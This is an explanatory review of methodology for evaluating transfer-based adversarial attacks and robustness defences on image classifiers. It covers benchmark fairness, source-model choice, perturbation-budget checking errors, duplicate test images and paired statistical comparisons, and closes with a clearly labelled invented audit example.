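*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), a benchmark of more than 30 methods, warned that a practical comparison might overturn some published conclusions. Wang, Ge and colleagues later collected over a hundred attacks and compared those of each type using the same images, budget and target models. Many newer attacks did worse than older ones. For example, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, which change how the attack uses gradients, had average success rates of 36.3% and 39.9%, compared with 52.7% for the older VT with momentum. Among attacks that alter the input, three newer than DI averaged about 40% to 42%, compared with 49.6% for DI.

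They argue that such attacks looked like progress partly because several papers unfairly compared a new input-altering attack with attacks that only change how gradients are used, which tend to be weaker. Admix averages 56.6%, ahead of VT, but the older input-altering attack DEM averages 68.1%.

Wang, Ge and colleagues therefore recommend comparing attacks within a category, but the result depends on how researchers define the categories. Wang, Ge and colleagues class VT as a gradient method, whereas Zhao and colleagues class it as an input alteration. Under the first scheme, VT and DI are in different categories, so a within-category comparison would miss the reversal described above.

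Their average also includes success on the source models, which isn't transfer. This matters most for attacks that use several sources. In one comparison with four source models, the CWA attack has a slightly higher average success rate than LGV (59.7% to 58.8%). Averaging the same results over only the nine targets that weren't sources puts LGV slightly ahead (44.4% to 43.2%).

They also found that some studies test perturbed images stored as floating-point numbers, although a real attacker would usually have to save them as image files. They recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG before testing. PNG only requires rounding each pixel value to a whole level, while JPG compression discards detail and can remove part of the perturbation. A study that uses JPG is therefore also testing whether the attack survives compression.

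### Defended targets and their clean errors

Zhao and colleagues chose 5,000 images that four undefended networks all classified correctly, but some defended networks misclassified many of them before any attack. The paper reports each defence's clean accuracy, so readers can see how many errors the attack added. The table shows the error rates of two defended targets. DiffPure uses a diffusion model to clean an image before classification. The CDA attack trains a network to generate perturbations, and the RFA attack uses an adversarially trained source model.

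| Target | No attack | PGD | CDA | RFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 8.3% | 13.1% | 62.0% | 69.4% |
| Adversarially trained network | 22.2% | 22.1% | 26.0% | 62.0% |

PGD added no errors to the adversarially trained network, but a table showing only attack success would list PGD's success rate as 22.1%. Errors on clean images probably also account for most of the 39.7% success rate against the adversarially trained target in Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark.

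The ranking of the two defences also depends on the attack. DiffPure has a lower error rate than the adversarially trained network under PGD, but a much higher one under CDA. In all three tests, the adversarially trained network has fewer added errors.

### Defended and undefended source models

RFA's success against the adversarially trained network suggests that attackers should choose a source whose training resembles the target's. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested this in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* with nine attacks, 92 undefended models and 89 defended ones. The table shows the target's average error rate under attack, with the increase over its clean error in parentheses.

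| Dataset and target | Undefended source | Defended source |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 77.4% (+71.4) | 25.3% (+19.3) |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 14.8% (+2.5) | 20.4% (+8.1) |
| ImageNet, undefended | 57.4% (+33.3) | 31.3% (+7.1) |
| ImageNet, defended | 30.0% (+1.7) | 32.3% (+4.0) |

Which kind of source model works better depends on the target. Against defended models, defended sources added 3.2 times as many errors as undefended ones on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 times as many on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that studies using only undefended sources can understate attack success by up to a factor of three. That factor applies to added errors, not total errors. On CIFAR-10, the defended models' total error rate rose from 14.8% to 20.4%, so they still withstood most attacks.

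They also modelled the choice as a game in which the attacker selects an attack and the defender decides whether to defend the model. Letting the attacker also choose a defended source model increased the expected damage by a factor of 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet.

The comparison uses the same attacks and test images for both groups of models, but the groups came partly from different collections. Their architectures and training data may therefore differ too, so the results can't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

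### When resizing helps or hurts

The source model can also determine whether a technique such as DI helps. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, ran a momentum attack on ImageNet with and without DI's random resizing and padding, using the same 1,000 images, four undefended targets and a budget of 16/255. With an ordinary ResNet-50 source, DI raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained source, it lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%. The adversarially trained source still had the higher success rate, but its lead shrank from 32 points to 7.

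To separate the effect of robustness from that of architecture, they then used six ResNet-50 source models that differed only in the perturbation budget during adversarial training. The target was a Swin-B, a type of vision transformer.

| Budget in the source's training | Success without DI | Success with DI | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 54.2% | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4% | 82.9% | −5.5 |
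| 1/255 | 86.0% | 79.1% | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4% | 65.9% | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2% | 51.3% | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4% | 37.8% | −6.6 |

Even slight adversarial training made DI harmful against this target. Against a second target, DI's effect was close to zero at 0.5/255 and 1/255 and clearly negative only at 2/255 and above.

Jiang and Chen suggest that resizing both hurts and helps. It turns the gradient away from the direction that works best on the original image, but averaging over resized versions also removes noise. An ordinary network's gradient is noisy, changing direction a lot after tiny changes to the image, so averaging helps it more. A robust network's gradient is already stable, so resizing turns it away from the best direction while removing little noise. They present this only as a possible mechanism.

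The effect is smaller on CIFAR-10 and within 1.5 points of zero on CIFAR-100. It also varies with the software. Jiang and Chen ran nominally the same momentum attack in two libraries with different default step counts, step sizes and image processing. With the robust source and the Swin-B target, the success rate without DI was 68.6% in the first library and 42.2% in the second. DI lowered these rates by 13.1 and 1.7 points. With the ordinary source, DI raised the success rate by 13.2 points in the first library and 0.2 in the second. The direction of DI's effect was the same in both libraries, but its size varied too much for the ten-point loss to serve as a general estimate.

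Zhao and colleagues' finding that DI outperforms its successors may therefore not apply to robust sources. Jiang and Chen also found that a robust source transfers better than an ordinary one to undefended ImageNet targets, whereas Fenaux and colleagues found the reverse on average. The two studies used different attacks and models, and these results don't show which difference is responsible for the disagreement.

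### Genuine transfer or a degraded image

A target model can misclassify an attacked image because it shares a weakness with the source model, or because the perturbation has made the picture harder to recognise. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that the usual test mixes these causes because it allows changes of up to 16/255 and counts any wrong label as success. They repeated the test with a limit of 4/255, and separately with attacks that had to produce a chosen label.

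Every test in the table used an ordinary ResNet-50 as the source model and the same three models with other architectures as targets. All the compared models had classified the 500 test images correctly. The last column shows how often the targeted attack fooled the source itself.

| Attack | Any wrong label, 16/255 | Any wrong label, 4/255 | Chosen label, 16/255 | Chosen label on source, 16/255 |
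|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| FAP | 17.1% | 5.7% | 0.1% | 73.0% |
| P2FA | 30.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 64.4% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 61.8% |
| AWT | 50.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| BFA | 51.4% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 27.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 100.0% |

The smaller budget lowered every transfer rate, but OPS stayed first and PGD last. BFA fell from second to fourth, swapping places with MEF, though these attacks were within two points of each other in both tests. With 500 images, differences that small are weak evidence of a change in ranking.

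The drop doesn't prove that the larger perturbations succeeded by degrading the image, because a smaller budget also weakens attacks that exploit weaknesses the models share. PGD had the same 16/255 limit as OPS but succeeded less than a tenth as often, so the permitted size alone can't explain OPS's success. How an attack uses its budget also matters, and some patterns may damage an image more than others.

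AWT's zero targeted transfer rate partly reflects a failed attack, since it produced the chosen label on its own source model in only 13.6% of cases. All the attacks had just ten steps, while Wang, Ge and colleagues allow 300 for targeted attacks. Targeted transfer can be well above zero with the same ResNet-50 source and budget of 16/255. In their benchmark, an attack called L2T made a Swin-B give the chosen label in 84.3% of cases under those conditions.

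Other evidence supports the concern about degraded images more directly. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 ImageNet images that seven models all classified correctly. They added random noise or changed the contrast, without using gradients. At least one model then changed its prediction on 9,615 of them, about half. The perturbation budget was 38/255, more than twice the usual 16/255, so the share would probably be lower in a typical transfer study.

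*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) examined the wrong labels that models gave to adversarial images. The attacks aimed at randomly chosen classes, but the study counted any wrong label from the target model as a successful transfer. About 71% of the successful examples received a label that was already among the model's five most likely for the clean image. For images of dogs and other canines, 84.6% of the wrong labels were other canines, although canines make up only 13% of the classes.

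Blurring a picture might also make a model confuse two dog breeds. But the attacks pushed the image away from its correct class, and the nearest alternative is often a similar breed, so they could cause the same confusion. The labels alone can't distinguish weaknesses the models share from general degradation of the image, but they show how little control an attacker may have over the result of a "successful" attack.

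Wang, Zheng and colleagues also found that a specialised attack can lose its advantage when the source changes. With the ordinary ResNet-50 source and ordinary targets, PGD transferred in 2.8% of cases and OPS in 14.3%. Among four adversarially trained networks, with a budget of 4/255, the average rates were 5.8% for PGD and 5.9% for OPS. A ranking of attacks on undefended networks may therefore not apply to defended ones.

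### The choice of test images

The large differences between images that Katzir and Elovici found on MNIST also appear on ImageNet, even among images that every model classifies correctly. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues labeled 9,615 images "fragile" because noise or contrast changes affected them, and found that attacks on these images transferred far more often than attacks on the rest. Images were also easier to attack when the model's second most likely class was nearly as probable as its first. The ratio of the two probabilities had a correlation of 0.58 with the number of successful PGD transfers.

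To test how much the choice of images could affect a typical study, researchers drew 1,000 images at random from a set of 19,025 and repeated the draw 10,000 times, keeping the models and attacks fixed. For a single pair of models, the highest and lowest transfer rates differed by up to 12.5 percentage points.

This is roughly what ordinary sampling error would produce. With 1,000 images, a transfer rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the extremes of 10,000 random samples would be about 12 points apart. Two randomly chosen samples would usually differ by less than 4.5 points, but a difference of that size is still larger than many reported improvements. Comparing results from papers that used different random samples can therefore be misleading.

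Removing the images with the highest and lowest probability ratios reduced the maximum difference to 7.6 points. Some of this reduction may have occurred because samples drawn from a smaller pool share more images. The result also no longer covers the easiest and hardest images.

As with duplicates, an unusually fragile sample of images distorts a comparison less when every attack is tested on the same images, unless the attacks respond differently to fragile ones. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues measured how much the rates changed, but not how often the ranking of two attacks reversed.

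### Different protocols for different questions

Some of these studies recommend conflicting protocols because they address different questions. Giving every attack the same number of copies, as Zhao and colleagues do, shows which alteration of the image works best, but not which complete attack is strongest for a given amount of computation, because attacks with equal copies can still require different amounts. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend reporting how much computation each attack uses, which would allow that comparison.

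A budget of 16/255 with any wrong label counted as success is reasonable for estimating how often an attacker can disrupt a system when fairly large changes are acceptable. It doesn't matter then whether the failure comes from a shared weakness or a degraded image. There is more reason to use the 4/255 budget favoured by Wang, Zheng and colleagues when studying shared weaknesses. Requiring a chosen label tests whether the attacker can control the mistake, but the attack needs enough steps to succeed on the source model first.

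The choice of source also depends on the purpose of the evaluation. One fixed source is enough to compare attack methods under one set of conditions. Estimating the danger to a defended system also requires defended sources, as Fenaux and colleagues recommend, because a real attacker can choose whichever source works best. For the same reason, an evaluation with a robust source should try the attack with and without DI and report the stronger result.

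Jiang and Chen count all images when they measure an attack's performance, but only correctly classified ones when they study gradients. Wang, Zheng and colleagues use only correctly classified images throughout. Counting all images measures how often a system is wrong under attack, while counting only correctly classified ones measures how many correct answers the attack overturns. In Jiang and Chen's data, switching from all images to those the target classified correctly changed DI's average effect from −10.3 to −12.1 points for the robust source and from +14.6 to +18.0 for the ordinary one. The effects kept the same direction, but their size changed by as much as some gains that papers report for new attacks.

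## How to check a robustness comparison

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give a checklist for catching common mistakes in tests of defences against adversarial examples in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They included each item because it would have exposed several flawed evaluations. But they call the list "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences fail at least one.

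Their list covers one defence at a time. Comparing two models also requires checking for duplicate images and for differences between the models' heads. It makes sense to do this before looking for a stronger attack, because a stronger attack can't correct for test images that also appear in the training data.

### The claim and the threat model

"Model A is more robust" is too vague to test. A testable version might be "PGD examples from a ResNet-18, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, fool model A less often than they fool model B on the CIFAR-10 test images that both models classify correctly."

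Carlini and colleagues recommend stating a threat model, which sets out the attacker's goals (targeted or untargeted), capabilities (the budget and its norm) and knowledge. It should always assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A comparison also needs to state its eligibility rule and whether its claim concerns one model's robustness or weaknesses that two models share.

Fixing these details in advance stops researchers from choosing the most flattering version of their claim afterwards. It also settles what would refute the claim. If researchers claim that their defence withstands changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.5, a successful attack that uses a change of length 3 doesn't refute them. A precise claim can still rest on bad measurements, which only the later checks can reveal.

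Baselines taken from earlier papers also need checking. Carlini and colleagues say that if a later attack reduced a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, new papers should use 80% as the baseline.

### Copies of test images

Researchers should search for duplicates in every dataset that influenced either model, including data used for pretraining or for training an image generator. In a transfer experiment, they can then label each test image by whether the source model, the target model, both or neither trained on a copy of it. They should report results separately for each group, along with the group's size and the method used to detect duplicates.

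If the difference between two models is the same on test images without known copies in the training data as on the full test set, those copies can't explain it. However, the search may have missed some copies, and results for a small group of images are imprecise. Testing a model that never trained on the copies can help check whether the copied test images are easier than the rest.

### When the training data are unavailable

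If a company releases a model without its training data, readers can't search that data for copies of test images. *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples* (Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári, 2019) presents a statistical test that needs only the model and the test set. The null hypothesis is that the model and the test set are independent.

The test compares two estimates of the model's ordinary error rate. The first is the usual share of misclassified test images, and the second is computed from adversarial examples made by shifting images. For each image the model classifies correctly, the attack searches shifts of up to five pixels in each direction and picks the one that causes the most confident mistake. It leaves an image in place if no such shift causes a mistake or if the model already misclassifies it.

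Shifting images in this way produces too many errors, so each error gets a weight of

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1+n(x)},$$

where $n(x)$ is the number of neighbouring images that the attack would shift onto $x$. Suppose the model misclassifies one image, correctly classifies three shifted versions of it, and the attack moves all three onto the misclassified one. If all four images are equally likely to appear in a test set, the ordinary error rate is 1/4. After the attack all four become errors, but each has a weight of 1/4, so the weighted error rate is also 1/4.

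If the model is independent of the test set, the two estimates should therefore agree, apart from sampling error. If the model has memorised the exact test images, it will get them right but may fail on shifted versions, and the weighted estimate will be higher.

For $m$ test images, let $T$ be the weighted error rate minus the ordinary one, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of this difference across images. Werpachowski and colleagues reject independence at a p-value of $\delta$ if

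$$|T| > \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{4.5\,\ln(3/\delta)}{m}.$$

With an assumed $\sigma$ of 0.3 and $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.42 percentage points for 50,000 images and 1.04 points for 10,000. The effect of a few duplicates could easily be smaller than either threshold.

Werpachowski and colleagues first applied the test to ImageNet's training set, which they knew the model depended on. Using all 1,271,167 images, they rejected independence for a VGG16 network with 99.9994% confidence. On the test set, the p-value was 0.96. They also trained 120 ResNet-50s and combined the results, which gave a p-value of 1.

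These results are weak evidence that the test set had no influence. When Werpachowski and colleagues used training subsets about as large as the test set, they couldn't detect the dependence they knew was there. A significant result also wouldn't identify the cause, because choosing a model by its test score can create dependence without any duplicate images.

The method assumes that a slightly shifted image is as likely to occur as the original. Werpachowski and colleagues therefore exclude MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images are centred or nearly centred. For CIFAR-10, it is still better to search the training set for copies of test images or to test on new images.

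### Matching accuracy, data and heads

Testing two models only on images that both classify correctly doesn't make them equally accurate, and the less accurate model may still have smaller margins on those images. Researchers could instead equalise clean accuracy by stopping the more accurate model's training early, but the models would then differ in training time, which also affects robustness.

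If the models had different training data, the most direct solution is to retrain both on the same cleaned set. Testing only on images without copies takes less compute, but it doesn't remove the other effects of the different training data.

Mismatched heads call for the two-by-two experiment, because the effect of one model's head can depend on the other's.

For defences with several parts, Carlini and colleagues also suggest removing everything meant to provide robustness, keeping the supporting parts, and attacking what remains. For example, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network usually has an accuracy of about 0% under PGD at 8/255. If adding only a cosine head raised this to 30%, the head would probably be causing the attack to fail, and an attack with a scale-invariant loss could confirm this.

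They also recommend transfer attacks, which test the full model on adversarial examples made against the model without its added layers. Suppose a direct attack leaves the full model with 60% accuracy, but the transferred examples leave it with 52%. The full model's robust accuracy is then at most 52%, and the direct attack was too weak. If the transferred examples fool the full model less often than the direct attack does, that is reassuring but doesn't show that the direct attack was strong.

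### The size of saved perturbations

Researchers can check the perturbation budget independently of the attack code by saving the adversarial images and using a separate script to find the largest difference in any pixel value from the original files. With a budget of 8/255, no value may change by more than 8 levels, and all values must stay between 0 and 255. The script should also run the model on the saved files to confirm the reported accuracy.

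Such a check can also reveal a budget that is too small. Many networks rescale pixel values before processing them. If the software divides the values by 0.25 and then applies a budget of 8/255, the attack can change each original pixel value by only 2 levels instead of 8. A comparison would be unfair if this happened to only one model.

A recent dispute over *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) shows how easily a budget error can occur. The paper proposed a defence that combines several versions of an image with predictions from several layers of a network. For CIFAR images, the defence stacks copies at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels and adds random noise, shifts and small changes in contrast and colour. To combine the layers' predictions, it adjusts the logits so that no layer or class can dominate, then takes one of the highest values for each class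 instead of the average.

With a ResNet-152 pretrained on ImageNet and no adversarial training, they reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255. Adding adversarial training raised these to about 78% and 51%. They also found that attacks on the model produced changes that people could interpret, and took this as a sign of robustness.

Three months later, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) reported an attack that reduced the defence's accuracy to nearly zero. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, starting each round from the previous round's result. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the code measured the budget from this new starting point instead of from the original image, so each round could add as many as 8 levels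 of change.

When Fort ran the code, the largest pixel change was about 15.8 levels after two rounds, 23.6 after three and 30.5 after four. After 20 rounds it could reach 160, which is twenty times the limit of 8. An attacker who can change pixels by 128 levels can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so we would learn nothing about this defence from an attack that succeeded at 160.

Jie Zhang, the attack's first author, agreed with Fort's assessment in December 2024, and Florian Tramèr, the senior author, publicly called the error an "unfortunate mistake". The corrected paper still reports that the attack, within the proper budget, reduces robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues now advise researchers to save adversarial images and check them with a separate script.

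Fort ran his own attack on a stronger version of the defence, which combined all 54 layers, and measured a preliminary accuracy of over 20% on CIFAR-100. He says that the original attack, which reduced accuracy to 14%, targeted a simpler demonstration version, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The 14% comes from only 100 test images, so its standard error is about 3.5 points. On the reported figures, the defence has some robustness, but its accuracy under attack is far below the 48% first reported.

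A perturbation within the budget can change what a picture appears to show. Fort showed a lecture audience two such images and a short list of classes. Most people agreed with the model's new labels, calling a house a road and a sea a mountain. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by asking people to label a random sample of successful attacks, since two selected images are not enough to tell.

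### Signs of a broken attack

Readers can spot some impossible published results without running any code. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, an attacker can replace every image with the same grey square. A classifier must then give every image the same label, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) describes a paper that reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at this budget.

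The same paper reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% with one, so leaving the images unchanged would have been a stronger attack. Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code and accuracy fell to 0%. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he describes a published defence with 92% accuracy on clean images and about 100% on a sample of attacked ones. Reversing the direction of the attack's steps reduced the defence's accuracy to 5%.

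A graph of accuracy against attack budget exposes less obvious errors. Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, and it should reach zero when the budget is unlimited. An iterative attack should also lower accuracy more than a one-step attack, and an attack with access to gradients should lower it more than one without.

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) ran several of these checks on CIFAR-10 networks. The SPSA attack estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. Every attack in the table except the unlimited version of PGD has a budget of 8/255.

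| Network | Clean | One-step attack | PGD | SPSA | Unlimited PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one-step attacks at 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained with gradient clipping | 93.0% | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% |

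The first network is more accurate under the one-step attack than on clean images, which is clear evidence that the attack is failing. Doubling the budget raises its accuracy further, to 88.5%. Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, keeps 4% accuracy under unlimited PGD, when it should have none.

Feature Scatter, another published defence, nearly passes these checks. Unlimited PGD reduces its accuracy to zero, PGD does better than the one-step attack, and the half-point difference between PGD and SPSA is negligible. Yet AutoAttack lowers its accuracy by a further 28.5 points. For the network with gradient clipping, SPSA does much worse than PGD, as expected of a model with useful gradients, but AutoAttack reduces accuracy to zero. An attack can therefore be weak even when a model passes every check, although a failed check does show that something is wrong.

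### Making the attack stronger

Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling an attack's steps and checking whether the success rate rises, to test whether the attack had enough. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a step size of 1/255, white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. Gradient-free attacks may need over 100,000 queries to the model. Starting from at least ten random points within the budget also helps. If one of the compared models needs more steps or restarts, the other should get them too.

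A stable success rate rules out a simple lack of computation, but the gradient may still be misleading, as with GAIRAT. The next step is to add a scale-invariant loss, a gradient-free attack and transfer attacks. The attacks need to differ in kind, since running several close variants of PGD adds little.

Even a varied set of attacks can miss weaknesses specific to one defence, as AutoAttack did with the self-ensemble. Random inputs make the gradient vary between runs, so an attack may need to average it over many runs to find a useful direction. Carlini and colleagues suggest first holding the random inputs constant. If the attack still fails, it probably has another fault. Once it works, researchers can restore the randomness gradually.

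After running several attacks, they can count an image as correctly classified only if the model withstands all of them. If $c_a(x_i)$ is 1 when the model classifies image $x_i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise, the accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_a c_a(x_i).$$

Two attacks might each leave 50 of 100 images correctly classified, with only 35 classified correctly under both. The combined accuracy is then 35%, while reporting either attack alone would give 50%. Both models need to be tested with the same set of attacks, or the one tested with more will look weaker.

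This calculation suits robust accuracy, which depends on whether any successful perturbation exists. For a transfer rate, it can overstate the danger, because an attacker who can't query the target can't know which of several perturbations will work on a given image. A comparison should therefore also report each attack's transfer rate separately.

### Standard errors and paired comparisons

If $T$ is the transfer rate on $n$ independent eligible images, its standard error is

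$$\text{SE}(T) = \sqrt{\frac{T(1-T)}{n}}.$$

For a rate of 40% on 1,000 images, this is 1.5 points, and the 95% interval is about 37% to 43%.

A comparison on the same images can be more precise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference for each test item, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the same advice. Both concern language models, but the calculation is the same for images. For two results $A$ and $B$,

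$$\text{Var}(A-B) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B).$$

Models often find the same images difficult, which makes the covariance positive and the variance of the difference smaller.

Suppose the same 1,000 adversarial images fool target A in 400 cases and target B in 360. They fool both targets in 310 cases, only A in 90 and only B in 50. If $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that fool only A and only B, the standard error of the difference is

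$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

The standard error of the 4-point difference is 1.2 points, so the 95% interval is 1.7 to 6.3 points. Treating the two results as independent would give a standard error of 2.2 points and an interval that includes zero.

Pairing also reduces the number of images a study needs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can calculate the sample size needed to detect a given difference. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between transfer rates of 40% and 37%, an unpaired comparison needs about 4,100 images for each target. If 14% of images fool exactly one target, as in the example, a paired comparison needs about 1,200.

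These formulas assume that each image provides independent evidence. Two copies of one photograph usually give the same result, so counting them separately makes the standard error too small. *evalci* handles related items by resampling whole groups. For duplicates, the procedure is:

1. Put all copies of the same picture in one group, and each remaining image in a group of its own.
2. Draw groups at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set.
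3. Include every image in each drawn group, together with its results for both targets.
4. Compute the difference, repeat thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Duplicate test images increase the standard error because their results are not independent. If the 1,000 images above were 500 pairs of copies with identical results, the standard error would rise from 1.2 to 1.7 points. The duplicates Barz and Denzler found in the CIFAR-100 test set would increase it by about 1%. Dependence matters more when a study makes many adversarial examples from each image. Katzir and Elovici made 100,000 examples from 1,000 digits, so their sample is closer to 1,000 independent observations than to 100,000.

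A statistical model can also estimate how closely results within a group agree. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that the usual version assumes the same level of agreement in every group. That assumption is doubtful when some groups contain exact copies and others contain pictures that are only similar. Resampling doesn't need it, but no method of computing the standard error removes the bias caused by copies in the training data.

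A larger test set doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose researchers train each of two methods with five random seeds, and robust accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of 1.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 2.9 points either way. Repeating the attack on one trained model measures only the variation from the attack, so it can't replace retraining.

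### An invented audit

In an invented study, a new adversarial training method gives a robust accuracy of 60% on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, compared with 45% for a baseline. An audit finds three problems:

- The new network's training set contains copies of 100 test images, which the baseline's training set does not.
- The new network has a cosine head without a scale factor, while the baseline has a linear head.
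- The study used only PGD with the cross-entropy loss.

The auditors retrain the new network with a linear head and attack all the networks with both cross-entropy and margin losses. The table shows the resulting robust accuracy. The baseline's accuracy is the same on the 100 copied images as on the other 900, so the copied images don't seem to be easier.

| New network's head | Attack loss | New network, copied images | New network, other images | New network, all images | Baseline |
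|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Cross-entropy | 87% | 57% | 60% | 45% |
| Linear | Cross-entropy | 80% | 50% | 53% | 45% |
| Cosine | Margin | 77% | 47% | 50% | 43% |
| Linear | Margin | 76% | 46% | 49% | 43% |

Removing the copied images reduces the new method's lead from 15 points to 12. Using a linear head for both networks reduces it to 5, and attacking with the margin loss reduces it to 3.

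The remaining 3-point difference might be due to chance. Suppose that, of the 900 images, there are 90 on which only the new network withstands the attack and 63 on which only the baseline does. The paired standard error is then 1.4 points, and the 95% interval is 0.3 to 5.7 points. This interval accounts for the choice of images but not for variation between training runs. If the researchers trained each network once, and each network's accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the standard error rises to 3.1 points and the interval includes zero.

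The contribution of each correction depends on the order:

| Order of corrections | Copies | Heads | Attack loss | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, heads, loss | 3 points | 7 points | 2 points | 3 points |
| Copies, loss, heads | 3 points | 1 point | 8 points | 3 points |

The heads appear to be the main problem if they are corrected first, but seem almost irrelevant once the loss has been corrected. This is because the cross-entropy attack works badly on the cosine head, so changing either the loss or the head removes most of the same error. The copies account for 3 points in any order, but only because this invented example uses a constant 30-point gap between copied and other images.

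Averaging the two orders would assign 4 points to the heads and 5 to the loss, but this is only a convention for dividing a shared effect. The margin-loss results are more informative about robustness. With that loss, the cosine network scores only 1 point higher than the linear one, so most of its 7-point lead under cross-entropy came from a weak attack. Reporting all four rows lets readers see this without relying on either order.
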